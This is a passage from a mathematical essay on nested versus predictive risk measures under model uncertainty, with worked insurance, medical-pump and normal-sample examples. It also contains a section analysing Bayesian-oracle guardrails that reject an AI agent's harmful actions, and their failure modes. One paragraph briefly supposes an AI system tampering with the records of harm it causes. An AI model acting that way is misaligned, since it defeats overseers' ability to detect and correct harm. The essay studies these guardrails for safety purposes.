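$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P_\theta)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\kappa(\bar P), \qquad \kappa = 1-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta).$$

With both levels at 0.9, the nested risk averages the worst tenth of outcomes within the worst tenth of models. Those outcomes make up 1% of the insurer's whole pool, and no 1% of the pool can have a higher mean loss than the worst 1%. So the nested risk is at most the predictive's CVaR at 0.99.

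The general proof uses the earlier description of CVaR as the largest expected loss over capped reweightings, which Hamel states for payoffs. In the nested risk, the outer layer multiplies the probability of model $\theta$ by some $w_\theta \le 1/(1-\beta)$. The inner layer multiplies the probability of outcome $x$ under that model by some $v_\theta(x) \le 1/(1-\alpha)$. Together they multiply the probability of each scenario by

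$$w_\theta\,v_\theta(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)} = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}.$$

The multipliers $v_\theta$ average 1 within each model and the $w_\theta$ average 1 over the models, so their products average 1 over the pool. The nested risk is thus the expected loss under one of the reweightings that CVaR at level $\kappa$ permits. CVaR is the largest such expected loss, and the loss in the pool has the predictive distribution, so the nested risk is at most the CVaR of the predictive distribution at level $\kappa$.

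The bound is exact for the warehouse with both levels at 0.9, where the nested risk and the predictive's CVaR at 0.99 are both 40 million. In the normal example with both levels at 0.99, the nested risk is 18.66, which is below the predictive's CVaR at 0.9999 of 19.79.

An analyst can use the bound to avoid simulating every model separately, since one simulation of the predictive gives an upper limit on the nested risk. But that limit is a CVaR at 0.9999, which is far out in the tail. Only ten of 100,000 simulated years fall in the worst 0.01%, so a reliable estimate would need many more simulated years.

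### Equal levels give no fixed order

The CVaR of the predictive can exceed the nested CVaR at equal levels, as in the fund's contract. The nested CVaR can also be the larger of the two outside the location case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hazard exists. If it exists, the loss is 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If it doesn't exist, there is no loss. All the CVaRs below are at level 0.9.

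If the hazard exists, the worst tenth of outcomes are all losses of 100, so the per-model risk is 100. Otherwise it is 0. The hazard exists with probability 0.1, so the average risk is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. Under the predictive, the probability of losing 100 is 0.01, so the CVaR is $0.01 \times 100/0.1 = 10$. The nested risk is 100, because the worst tenth of the distribution of per-model risks is all at 100.

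The nested risk is thus the same as for a sure loss of 100, although the probability of any loss is only 1%. Anyone who uses CVaR at 0.9 already accepts this for a 10% chance of losing 100, which also has a CVaR of 100. A second layer extends this to a 1% chance, and a third at the same level would extend it to 0.1%. The result depends on the insurer describing the 1% as a hazard that may or may not exist. If a single model gave the same 1% chance directly, all three combinations would be 10.

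The earlier decomposition of the tail explains both orders. The predictive's tail can contain a different fraction of each model's scenarios, whereas nested CVaR can reweight the models but always uses the worst tenth of each. For the hazard, nested CVaR treats a worst tenth that makes up 1% of the pool as though it filled the whole tail, which raises the nested risk. For the contract, both models have the same CVaR, so reweighting them has no effect and only the risk of the predictive can rise.

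For entropic risk, setting the outer parameter equal to the inner one always reproduces the risk of the predictive. CVaR has no such rule. The last column of this table gives the outer level at which the nested CVaR would equal the CVaR of the predictive:

| Example | Level used | Average | Predictive | Nested | Matching outer level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
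| Normal loss | 0.99 | 10.66 | 13.33 | 18.66 | about 0.56 |
| Warehouse | 0.9 | 26.5 | 34 | 40 | 0.625 |
| Fund's contract | 0.9 | 50 | 62.5 | 50 | none |

An insurer therefore cannot rely on a fixed outer level to make nested CVaR at least as cautious as blending. For the contract, even the worst case over models gives a lower risk than blending does.

### Mean plus variance, and VaR

Plain variance is not suitable for nesting, because the variance of a variance is in different units from either layer. The mean plus $\delta$ times the variance avoids this problem. Let $m_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ be the mean and variance under model $\theta$. Both the nested risk and the risk of the predictive equal the average risk plus a further term. That term is $\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(m_\theta)$ for the predictive and $\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(m_\theta + \delta v_\theta)$ for the nested risk. Expanding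 the second variance gives

$$R_{\text{nest}} - R_{\text{pred}} = 2\delta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(m_\theta, v_\theta) + \delta^3\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(v_\theta).$$

The nested risk is higher than the risk of the predictive if models with higher means also tend to have higher variances. They do in the warehouse example, where with $\delta = 0.01$ the average risk is 6.25, the risk of the predictive is 6.36 and the nested risk is 6.41. If all the models have the same variance, the nested risk equals the risk of the predictive. If models with high means have sufficiently low variances, the nested risk is lower.

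Nested VaR has no fixed order relative to the predictive's VaR at the same level, but the predictive's VaRs at two other levels bracket it. Let $v$ be the nested VaR with inner level $\alpha$ and outer level $\beta$. With posterior probability at least $\beta$, the true model's VaR is at most $v$, and the loss then stays at or below $v$ with probability at least $\alpha$. The predictive probability of a loss of at most $v$ is therefore at least $\alpha\beta$. For any amount below $v$, more than $1-\beta$ of the posterior lies on models whose VaR is above that amount. Each of these models gives a probability greater than $1-\alpha$ to exceeding it. So

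$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha\beta}(\bar P) \;\le\; \mathrm{VaR}_\beta\big(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(P_\theta)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{VaR}_{1-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}(\bar P).$$

When both levels are 0.99, the nested VaR lies between the predictive distribution's VaRs at levels 0.9801 and 0.9999. In the normal example, those bounds are 10.28 and 18.60, and the nested VaR is 16.28.

### The orderings by risk measure

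In the table, "nested" means that both layers use the measure named in the row. The inner and outer parameters are $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ for entropic risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for CVaR and VaR. The average risk and the risk of the predictive use the inner parameter.

| Risk measure | Average and predictive | Average and nested | Predictive and nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Equal | Equal | Equal |
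| Variance | Average ≤ predictive, with equality if all the means agree | Average ≤ nested for mean plus variance; plain variance has mismatched units | For mean plus variance, predictive ≤ nested if means and variances are not negatively correlated across models; otherwise either order |
| Entropic | Average ≤ predictive | Average ≤ nested | Nested ≤ predictive if $\lambda \le \gamma$; equal if $\lambda = \gamma$; predictive ≤ nested if $\lambda \ge \gamma$ |
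| CVaR | Average ≤ predictive, with equality if the models share an $\alpha$-quantile | Average ≤ nested | Predictive ≤ nested if only the location is uncertain and $\beta \ge \alpha$; nested ≤ predictive if all per-model CVaRs agree; otherwise either order |
| VaR | Either order | Either order | Either order, but nested lies between the predictive's VaRs at $\alpha\beta$ and $1-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ |
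| Maximum | Average ≤ predictive, with equality if all the maxima agree | Average ≤ nested, with equality if all the maxima agree | Equal |

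## Limits on the probability of harm, for one use and for many

Safety rules often ignore the size of a loss and limit only the probability of some harmful event $H$, such as a fatal overdose. Let $h_\theta = P_\theta(H)$ be the probability of that event under model $\theta$. A probability is the expectation of a loss that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so it is linear in the distribution:

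$$\bar P(H) = \int h_\theta\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The risk of the predictive therefore equals the average risk, as it does for any expected value. For the loss of the whole warehouse, both are 8%.

Only the nested form can differ. With VaR at level $1-\delta$ as the outer measure, it asks whether the true harm probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. A regulator can therefore impose either of two limits:

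$$\text{predictive: } \bar P(H) \le \varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \text{nested: } \pi(h_\theta \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Engineers and statisticians use the nested kind, which they call chance constraints. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) requires a decision to meet its critical conditions with posterior probability at least $\eta$. The method draws many parameter values from an approximate posterior, keeps a subset with total weight of at least $\eta$, and enforces the conditions for every value it keeps. A variant that takes less computation enforces them only at the posterior mean of the parameters, which leaves the posterior probability of a violation uncontrolled. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) has the same two-level form, but its outer probability is over the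 random sample of scenarios, as in a tolerance bound, rather than over a posterior.

### What each limit implies about the other

Take $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Suppose first that the predictive limit holds. The models with $h_\theta \ge \varepsilon/\delta$ contribute at least $\varepsilon/\delta$ times their posterior probability to the average, and the other models contribute at least zero, so

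$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \int h_\theta\,\pi(d\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\;\pi\!\left(h_\theta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right).$$

If the predictive probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$, then by Markov's inequality the posterior probability that the true harm probability is $\varepsilon/\delta$ or more is at most $\delta$. For example, if the predictive probability is at most 0.1%, there is at most a 5% chance that the true one is 2% or more. This bound can't be tightened in general, because a 5% chance that the harm probability is 2%, and a 95% chance that it is zero, give a predictive probability of exactly 0.1%.

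Now suppose that the nested limit holds, and let $q \le \delta$ be the posterior probability of the models with $h_\theta > \varepsilon$. Those models contribute at most $q$ to the average, since no probability exceeds 1, and the rest contribute at most $(1-q)\varepsilon$. The sum $(1-q)\varepsilon + q$ rises with $q$, so

$$\bar P(H) \;\le\; (1-\delta)\varepsilon + \delta.$$

The bound is 5.095%, about 51 times the stated limit of 0.1%. A posterior attains it by giving a 5% chance that harm is certain and a 95% chance that the probability of harm is exactly 0.1%. The right-hand side equals $1-(1-\varepsilon)(1-\delta)$, so the bound restates the previous section's lower bracket for nested VaR in terms of probabilities.

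The second bound is more worrying, because a nested limit with $\delta = 0.05$ allows a 5% chance that harm is certain, however small $\varepsilon$ is. To guarantee a predictive probability of at most 0.1%, both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have to be about 0.1% or less, and setting each to 0.05% is enough. Conversely, by the first bound, a predictive limit of $\varepsilon\delta$ guarantees the nested limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that predictive limit is one in 20,000.

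If the outer CVaR of $h_\theta$ at level $1-\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, both limits hold, because CVaR is never below the mean or the VaR at the same level.

### A 1% chance, taken 100 times

Suppose a company is about to supply 100 medical pumps and estimates a 1% chance that any given pump will deliver an overdose. The engineers may know from long experience that components fail independently in 1% of pumps. Or they may think there is a 1% chance of a design fault that would make every pump overdose its patient, and otherwise expect no overdoses. An intermediate case is a 10% chance of a bad batch in which each pump independently fails with probability 10%.

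| | Known 1% failure rate | 10% chance of a 10% rate | 1% chance of certain harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability for one pump | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected overdoses among 100 pumps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one overdose | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of 100 overdoses | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1% |
| CVaR at 0.99 of the total | 4.4 | 15.5 | 100 |

For the known rate, the probability of at least one overdose is $1 - 0.99^{100}$. The worst 1% of outcomes includes about 0.34 percentage points with five or more overdoses and 0.66 percentage points with four, which gives the mean of 4.4 overdoses.

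One pump has the same predictive distribution in all three cases, so no predictive criterion applied to each pump separately can distinguish them. A predictive criterion applied to the total for all 100 pumps can, because the total has a different predictive distribution in each case. The model uncertainty appears in the predictive as dependence between the pumps, which only a joint distribution can represent.

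Which case is worst depends on what the company is trying to avoid. If a single overdose would close it down, the known failure rate is by far the worst, with a 63% chance of ruin. If it could compensate a handful of patients but not 100, the suspected design fault is the worst. In general, the chance of a clean record over $n$ uses satisfies

$$\int (1-h_\theta)^n\,\pi(d\theta) \;\ge\; \big(1-\bar P(H)\big)^n$$

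by Jensen's inequality. For a given probability per use, then, doubt about the model can only make a clean record more likely. It also raises the variance of the total, which is 0.99 for the known rate and 99 for the suspected fault.

A nested limit on one pump can also distinguish the cases, but which one it accepts depends on the two thresholds. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it accepts the suspected fault and rejects the known failure rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, it does the opposite.

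All of this assumes that the 100 pumps are in use before the first overdose is discovered. If the company released them one at a time and stopped after the first overdose, at most one could occur. The expected number would then be 0.01 for the suspected fault and 0.63 for the known failure rate. A shared fault is dangerous when the company commits to many uses before discovering it.

### The many-uses limit

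As the number of uses grows, the predictive criterion on the total turns into a nested risk. Let $A_n$ be the average loss over $n$ uses that are independent once the model is known, let $m_\theta$ be the mean loss under model $\theta$, and suppose that the standard deviation of one loss is at most $\sigma$ under every model. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(m_\theta) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A_n) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(m_\theta) + \frac{\sigma}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt n}.$$

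The outer terms contain the nested risk with an expectation inside and CVaR outside. The middle term is the CVaR of the predictive distribution of the average loss.

The left inequality holds because $A_n$ has mean $m_\theta$ under each model, so it is $m_\theta$ plus mean-zero noise, and adding such noise never lowers CVaR. For the right inequality, $A_n$ is the sum of $m_\theta$ and $A_n - m_\theta$, so by the pooling condition its CVaR is at most the sum of their CVaRs. CVaR multiplies no probability by more than $1/(1-\alpha)$, so the CVaR of $A_n - m_\theta$ is at most $E|A_n - m_\theta|/(1-\alpha)$. That expectation is at most $\sigma/\sqrt n$, because the standard deviation of an average of $n$ independent losses is at most $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

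For the pumps, the CVaR at 0.99 of the fraction that overdose changes as follows:

| Number of pumps | Known 1% failure rate | 10% chance of a 10% rate | 1% chance of certain harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.155 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Over many uses, outcome risk averages out but model uncertainty remains. In the earlier normal example, the CVaR at 0.99 per use falls from 13.33 for one use to 8.07 for 100, and approaches 8.00 as the number of uses grows. This limit depends only on the posterior standard deviation of the mean. The limit also fixes the outer level of the nested risk at the level the user chose for the total.

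Huggenberger and Albrecht (2022), in *Risk Pooling and Solvency Regulation*, find that the riskiness of the average claim never increases with the size of the pool if the losses are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Losses that share an unknown model are exchangeable. For CVaR, the result follows from writing the average of $n+1$ losses as the average of the $n+1$ averages that each leave one loss out. These all have the same CVaR, and averaging them cannot raise it.

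Insurance mathematicians have mostly studied the case of one known model. For that case, Föllmer and Knispel (2011), in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*, show that the capital per contract under CVaR falls to the mean loss as the number of contracts $n$ grows, and that the excess over the mean shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. When they take the worst case over a set of models, the capital per contract tends, under their conditions, to the largest mean in the set. For many warehouses governed by one of the two earlier models, that limit would be the harsh model's mean of 11 million.

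Entropic risk behaves differently. Föllmer and Knispel point out that it adds up over independent positions, so the capital per contract doesn't fall at all when the model is known. When the contracts share an unknown model, it rises. The per-model risk of the total is $n r_\theta$, where $r_\theta$ is the per-model risk of one contract, and dividing the entropic risk of the total by $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n\gamma}\log\int e^{n\gamma r_\theta}\,\pi(d\theta) = N(n\gamma),$$

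the nested entropic risk from the previous section with its outer parameter multiplied by $n$. At $\gamma = 0.1$, an insurer would need 17.3 million for one warehouse, 19.2 million each for two and 23.7 million each for ten, on the way to the worst case over models of 25.0 million. An insurer with this risk measure becomes a worst-case reasoner about models merely by growing.

Nendel (2026), in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Unexpected Losses and Risk Ratios for Co-Monotonic Alternatives*, proves convergence to the mean for a much wider class of risk measures, including every one that scales with the losses. His theorem requires a law of large numbers, under which average losses settle at a predictable value. He stresses that this condition concerns the joint distribution of the losses and is hard to verify even when the distribution of each loss is well understood. With an unknown shared model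 it usually fails, because the average settles at $m_\theta$ and nobody knows $\theta$ in advance. He also computes how far an institution could underestimate its risk by assuming diversification when the losses rise and fall together. For losses with the same distribution, the ratio of the actual risk to the estimated risk tends to the risk of a single loss divided by its mean. Here that limit is $1/0.01 = 100$, compared with a ratio of about 23 for the first 100 pumps.

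Bank regulation uses a formula of the same form. *Markov chain Monte Carlo estimation of default and recovery* (2010) describes how the loss rate in a large diversified loan portfolio approaches its expected value given a common economic factor. Capital is the 0.999 quantile of that conditional expectation, so the inner risk measure is an expectation and the outer one is VaR. However, the common factor represents the state of the economy, which is outcome risk because it changes over the years, whereas an unknown model stays the same.

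### The Bayesian oracle: searching for a cautious model

Limiting the predictive probability of harm does not directly limit the probability of harm under the true model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability under the true model, so that a guardrail could reject an AI system's proposed action whenever the bound is too high. They assume access to the posterior over models (which they call theories) and to each model's probability of harm. To motivate the approach, they imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom holds the correct theory. Averaging their harm estimates works badly if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is always safe, and weighting members by plausibility prevents that estimate from coming from someone whose theory the data have nearly ruled out.

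The first bound is for independent observations from one distribution. The guardrail picks the model $\tilde\theta$ that maximises posterior probability times harm probability. For the warehouse, with the loss of the whole building as the harm, that product is $0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.03$ for the mild model and $0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.05$ for the harsh one, so the guardrail uses the harsh model's 20%. If the models are countable and distinct, and the true model $\theta^*$ has positive prior probability, then after some finite number of observations the true harm probability never exceeds the guardrail's, $h_{\theta^*} \le h_{\tilde\theta}$. This is because, with enough data, the true model has a higher posterior probability than any other, so $\tilde\theta$ can have at least as large a product only if its harm probability is at least as large. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations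 needed.

The second bound does not assume independence, which matters because an agent's choices affect what it observes. Let $\pi_t(\theta^*)$ be the posterior probability of the true model after $t$ observations. Each observation multiplies $1/\pi_t(\theta^*)$ by the predictive probability of that observation divided by its probability under the true model. When the true model generates the data, this factor has an expectation of at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $1/\pi_t(\theta^*)$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true model never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability.

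It is therefore enough to check the models that are still reasonably probable. Bengio and colleagues rank the models by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and the models above it. Call this finite set $\mathcal I_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta\,\pi_0(\theta^*)$, where $\pi_0$ is the prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

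$$h_{\theta^*} \;\le\; \max_{\theta\in\mathcal I_\alpha} h_\theta \qquad\text{at every time and for every proposed action.}$$

(Here $\alpha$ is a cutoff, not the level of a risk measure.) For the warehouse, any cutoff up to 0.25 keeps both models and gives a limit of 20% on the probability of harm. A higher cutoff keeps only the mild model, which lowers the limit to 4%. If each model had a prior probability of one half and $\delta$ were 0.05, the guarantee would hold only with a cutoff below 0.025.

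This resembles the nested limit, but an outer VaR excludes the most harmful models up to a total probability of $\delta$, while the set $\mathcal I_\alpha$ excludes models that are individually improbable, however many there are. Suppose one model has posterior probability 0.9 and predicts no harm, while ten others have 0.01 each and predict certain harm. A cutoff of 0.05 excludes all ten and gives a bound of zero, although the predictive probability of harm is 10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no prior could satisfy its condition at $\delta = 0.05$ with a cutoff that high. But a cutoff chosen for convenience can make the "cautious" guardrail less cautious than plain averaging.

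### The exploding bandit

The paper's experiment supports this. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and if a reward exceeds a threshold, a device explodes and the episode ends. The rewards depend on an unknown string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 candidate models, all equally likely at first. Episodes last at most 25 steps. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for several rejection thresholds $C$. They compared guardrails based on the two bounds with one that used the predictive harm probability and one that used the true model, which would be unknown in practice.

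With a cutoff near 0, the guardrail from the second bound rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With a cutoff near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like the predictive guardrail, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The guardrail from the first bound was about as conservative as the second was with a low cutoff.

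The guarantee is hard to use in this setting because the true model has a prior probability of only 1/1,024. A guarantee at $\delta = 0.05$ therefore requires a cutoff below 0.00005, and a cutoff above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. The bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, guardrails with large cutoffs usually underestimated the danger. Their good overall record came from less dangerous actions. This toy experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious search to the predictive probability. Bengio and colleagues list how to control overcaution as an open problem.

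Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at $C = 0.1$. An agent that takes a permitted 10% risk at each of 25 steps dies with probability $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Perfect knowledge of the model doesn't keep the total risk low if the limit applies to each step and the risk accumulates over the episode. Keeping the total risk below 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per step.

The cautious search has a clearer advantage where data cannot distinguish between models. Bengio and colleagues consider one model of when harm occurs and another of when the system records that harm occurred. The two make identical predictions while the recording works, so data from that period cannot favour either. Averaging them would lower the first model's estimate of the risk, whereas taking the maximum preserves that estimate if the cutoff is low enough to include the model. If tampering with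 the records counts as harm under the first model, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

### Objections and later guardrails

Bengio and colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. A 2026 forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, accepts the theorems but objects that the guarantee depends entirely on the true model having positive prior probability. Checking this for a system that acts in the open world would mean checking that its picture of the world is adequate, which the post argues is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve.

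An example in the paper's appendix shows how the guardrails can fail when the prior leaves out the true model. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior allows only a 90% or a 10% chance of heads. The posterior then swings between these two models forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. If heads is the harmful event, both guardrails will estimate its probability at 10% infinitely often, when the truth is 50%. The predictive probability fails in the same way, so the example is no reason to prefer averaging, but it is a reason to doubt any limit based on too short a list of models.

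Later proposals from the same research programme rely on the predictive probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for a predictor trained to approximate the posterior. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, by a set amount relative to staying silent. A separate threshold applies to the whole deployment, again measured under the posterior. They bound the chance that training produces a predictor that exceeds this second threshold by a product of two factors: the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among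 those with similar training loss, and how much training can multiply that share. They argue that the product is small but don't prove it.

The 2024 bound concerns harm under the true model, while the 2026 bound is explicitly relative to the posterior and doesn't cover whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. The later paper does treat the risk of the whole deployment as something to limit separately, which the pump example shows is necessary, but it doesn't derive that limit from the limit on single answers. Suppose the background probability of harm is 0.01%, and each of 100 answers adds 0.001 percentage points. No answer raises the log-odds by more than 0.1, but together they raise the probability to 0.11% and the log-odds by 2.4. Bengio and colleagues assume that the guardrail would keep the whole deployment within its threshold if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.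 For a long deployment, someone would have to check that assumption by computing the risk from all the answers together.

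## What each number promises, and how the promises change with data

Each of the three figures is a claim that later evidence can contradict. The risk of the predictive is a claim about the next loss, while average risk and nested risk are claims about the risk under the true model, which nobody observes directly.

| Figure | Claim | Evidence against it, over many separate problems |
|---|---|---|
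| Predictive VaR at $\alpha$ | The next loss exceeds this figure with probability at most $1-\alpha$, averaged over the posterior | More than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the losses exceed their figures |
| Predictive CVaR at $\alpha$ | With the best threshold, the expected cost in the threshold formula equals this figure | The costs average more than the figures |
| Average risk | The true model's risk has this posterior mean | The true risks average more or less than the figures |
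| Nested VaR at $\beta$ | With posterior probability at least $\beta$, the true model's risk is no higher than this figure | The true risks exceed their figures in more than a fraction $1-\beta$ of the problems |
| Nested CVaR at $\beta$ | Over the worst $1-\beta$ of the posterior, the true model's risk has this mean | The costs, computed from true risks instead of losses, average more than the figures |

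An auditor can test the two predictive claims with one loss from each problem. Testing the other three requires knowing the true risk. For a VaR at 0.99, that takes thousands of losses from the same source, or a simulation in which the auditor chose the true model.

All five claims are averages over the posterior, so they hold across many problems if the prior matches how often each model is true. Three quarters of the warehouses with the same evidence as the insurer's would then follow the mild model and one quarter the harsh one, and their true CVaRs would average 26.5 million. Each warehouse's true CVaR is either 22 or 40 million, so the average risk is wrong for every individual warehouse.

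### Best estimates under two penalties

The average risk is still the best estimate of the true risk if the penalty for an error is its square. Write $r_\theta$ for the per-model risk and $a$ for the reported figure. Then

$$E_\pi\big[(r_\theta-a)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r_\theta) + \big(E_\pi[r_\theta]-a\big)^2,$$

and only the last term depends on $a$. It vanishes when $a$ is the posterior mean.

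Squared error treats an overestimate of 10 million and an underestimate of 10 million as equally bad. Suppose instead that each million of underestimate costs $c_1$ and each million of overestimate costs $c_2$. Raising $a$ slightly adds cost at the rate $c_2$ if the true risk is below $a$ and saves cost at the rate $c_1$ if it is above. The two effects balance when

$$\pi(r_\theta \le a) = \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}.$$

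The best estimate is therefore a posterior quantile of the true risk, which is a nested risk with VaR as the outer measure. An outer level of 0.95 is right for someone who considers underestimating the risk 19 times as bad as overestimating it.

This also gives nested CVaR a meaning. Nested CVaR at level $\beta = c_1/(c_1+c_2)$ minus the average risk is the lowest attainable expected penalty, measured in units of $c_2$. For the warehouse at $\beta = 0.9$, the best estimate is 40 million. It overshoots by 18 million with probability 0.75, so the expected penalty is 13.5 million, which is the nested CVaR of 40 million minus the average risk of 26.5 million.

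In *Should industrial uncertainty analysis be Bayesian?*, Keller, Parent and Pasanisi use both penalties to criticise the habit of computing every quantity from the predictive distribution. The predictive probability of a flood is the posterior mean of the true flood probability, so an engineer who reports it has implicitly accepted squared error. Squared error penalises underestimates and overestimates equally, although an underestimate might be far more harmful.

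The predictive quantile minimises a lopsided penalty on the error in forecasting the next loss, rather than on the error in estimating the true quantile. At level 0.99, each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast is penalised 99 times as heavily as each unit by which it falls short. Keller and colleagues consider this reasonable when the decision depends mainly on the next observation, such as choosing the height of a dam before seeing the year's highest water. They warn against treating the predictive as a description of the river, because it describes someone's knowledge of the river.

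### Ten losses from a normal distribution

Suppose an analyst has ten independent losses from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and wants a VaR at 0.99. The sample mean is $\bar x$, and the sample standard deviation, computed with a divisor of 9, is $s$. The prior density for $(\mu,\sigma)$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so it is uniform in $\mu$ and gives standard deviations between 1 and 2 the same weight as those between 10 and 20.

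Under the posterior,

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\sqrt{V/9}}, \qquad \mu = \bar x + \frac{\sigma U}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $V$ has a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom and $U$ is an independent standard normal variable. The true VaR is $\mu + z\sigma$ with $z = 2.326$.

The plug-in figure replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with their estimates, giving $\bar x + 2.33s$.

For the average risk, the posterior mean of $\mu$ is $\bar x$, and that of $\sigma$ is

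$$s\,E\big[(V/9)^{-1/2}\big] = s\,\frac{3\,\Gamma(4)}{\sqrt2\,\Gamma(4.5)} = 1.094\,s.$$

The average VaR is therefore $\bar x + 2.326 \times 1.094\,s = \bar x + 2.55s$. It is higher than the plug-in figure because the posterior for $\sigma$ has a longer upper tail.

The next loss is $\mu + \sigma Z$ with $Z$ standard normal. It exceeds $\bar x$ by $\sigma(U/\sqrt{10} + Z)$, where the term in parentheses is normal with variance 1.1. Divided by $s\sqrt{1.1}$, this difference has Student's $t$ distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, whose 0.99 quantile is 2.821. So the predictive VaR is $\bar x + 2.821\sqrt{1.1}\,s = \bar x + 2.96s$.

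The nested VaR with outer level 0.95 is the figure $\bar x + ks$ that the true VaR stays below with probability 0.95. Substituting for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ turns the condition $\mu + z\sigma \le \bar x + ks$ into

$$\frac{U + z\sqrt{10}}{\sqrt{V/9}} \;\le\; k\sqrt{10}.$$

The left side has a noncentral $t$ distribution, which is a $t$ distribution with a constant added to the normal variable in the numerator. Here the constant is 7.36 and the 0.95 quantile is 12.59, so $k = 12.59/\sqrt{10} = 3.98$.

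For any multiple $k$, the probability that the next loss exceeds $\bar x + ks$ equals the probability that a $t$ variable with 9 degrees of freedom exceeds $k/\sqrt{1.1}$. The noncentral $t$ distribution gives the probability that the true VaR exceeds $\bar x + ks$.

| | Multiple of $s$ above the mean | Next loss is higher | True VaR is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 2.33 | 2.7% | 55% |
| Average | 2.55 | 1.9% | 42% |
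| Predictive | 2.96 | 1.0% | 24% |
| Nested at 95% | 3.98 | 0.2% | 5% |

The next loss has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the predictive figure, but there is a 24% chance that this figure understates the true VaR. The nested figure has only a 5% chance of understating it, but requires more capital, which the next loss would exceed in about 1 in 470 cases. If an analyst reports the average risk as capital at the 0.99 level, losses will exceed it almost twice as often as that level implies.

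The order in the table depends on the sample size. With two losses, the posterior for $\sigma$ has such a heavy tail that the average VaR is infinite. The predictive VaR is then 39.0 sample standard deviations above the mean, and the nested VaR at 95% is slightly lower, at 37.1.

### Prediction limits and tolerance limits

Statisticians in quality control worked with both kinds of figure long before financial regulators did. A factory that has tested ten tablets may want a limit that the next tablet will respect, or a limit that nearly all tablets will respect. Chen and van der Vaart (2022), in *Bayesian tolerance regions, with an application to linear mixed models*, set out the two definitions. Let $q_\theta = P_\theta(X \le c)$ be the fraction of losses that a limit $c$ covers under model $\theta$. With the levels used above, the requirements are

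$$\text{prediction limit: } \int q_\theta\,\pi(d\theta) \ge 0.99, \qquad \text{tolerance limit: } \pi(q_\theta \ge 0.99) \ge 0.95.$$

If a limit covers 98.9% of losses under some model, that model contributes almost its full posterior weight to the requirement for a prediction limit and nothing to the requirement for a tolerance limit. The lowest prediction limit is the predictive VaR at 0.99. The lowest tolerance limit is the nested VaR, which is the 0.95 quantile of the posterior for the true 0.99 quantile. Chen and van der Vaart observe that the pharmaceutical industry seems to prefer tolerance limits.

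They trace the Bayesian tolerance limit to Aitchison (1964), who derived it from a utility analysis and discussed the normal sample. He later extended this work to prediction limits. Guttman (1970), in *Statistical tolerance regions*, covers both classical and Bayesian versions.

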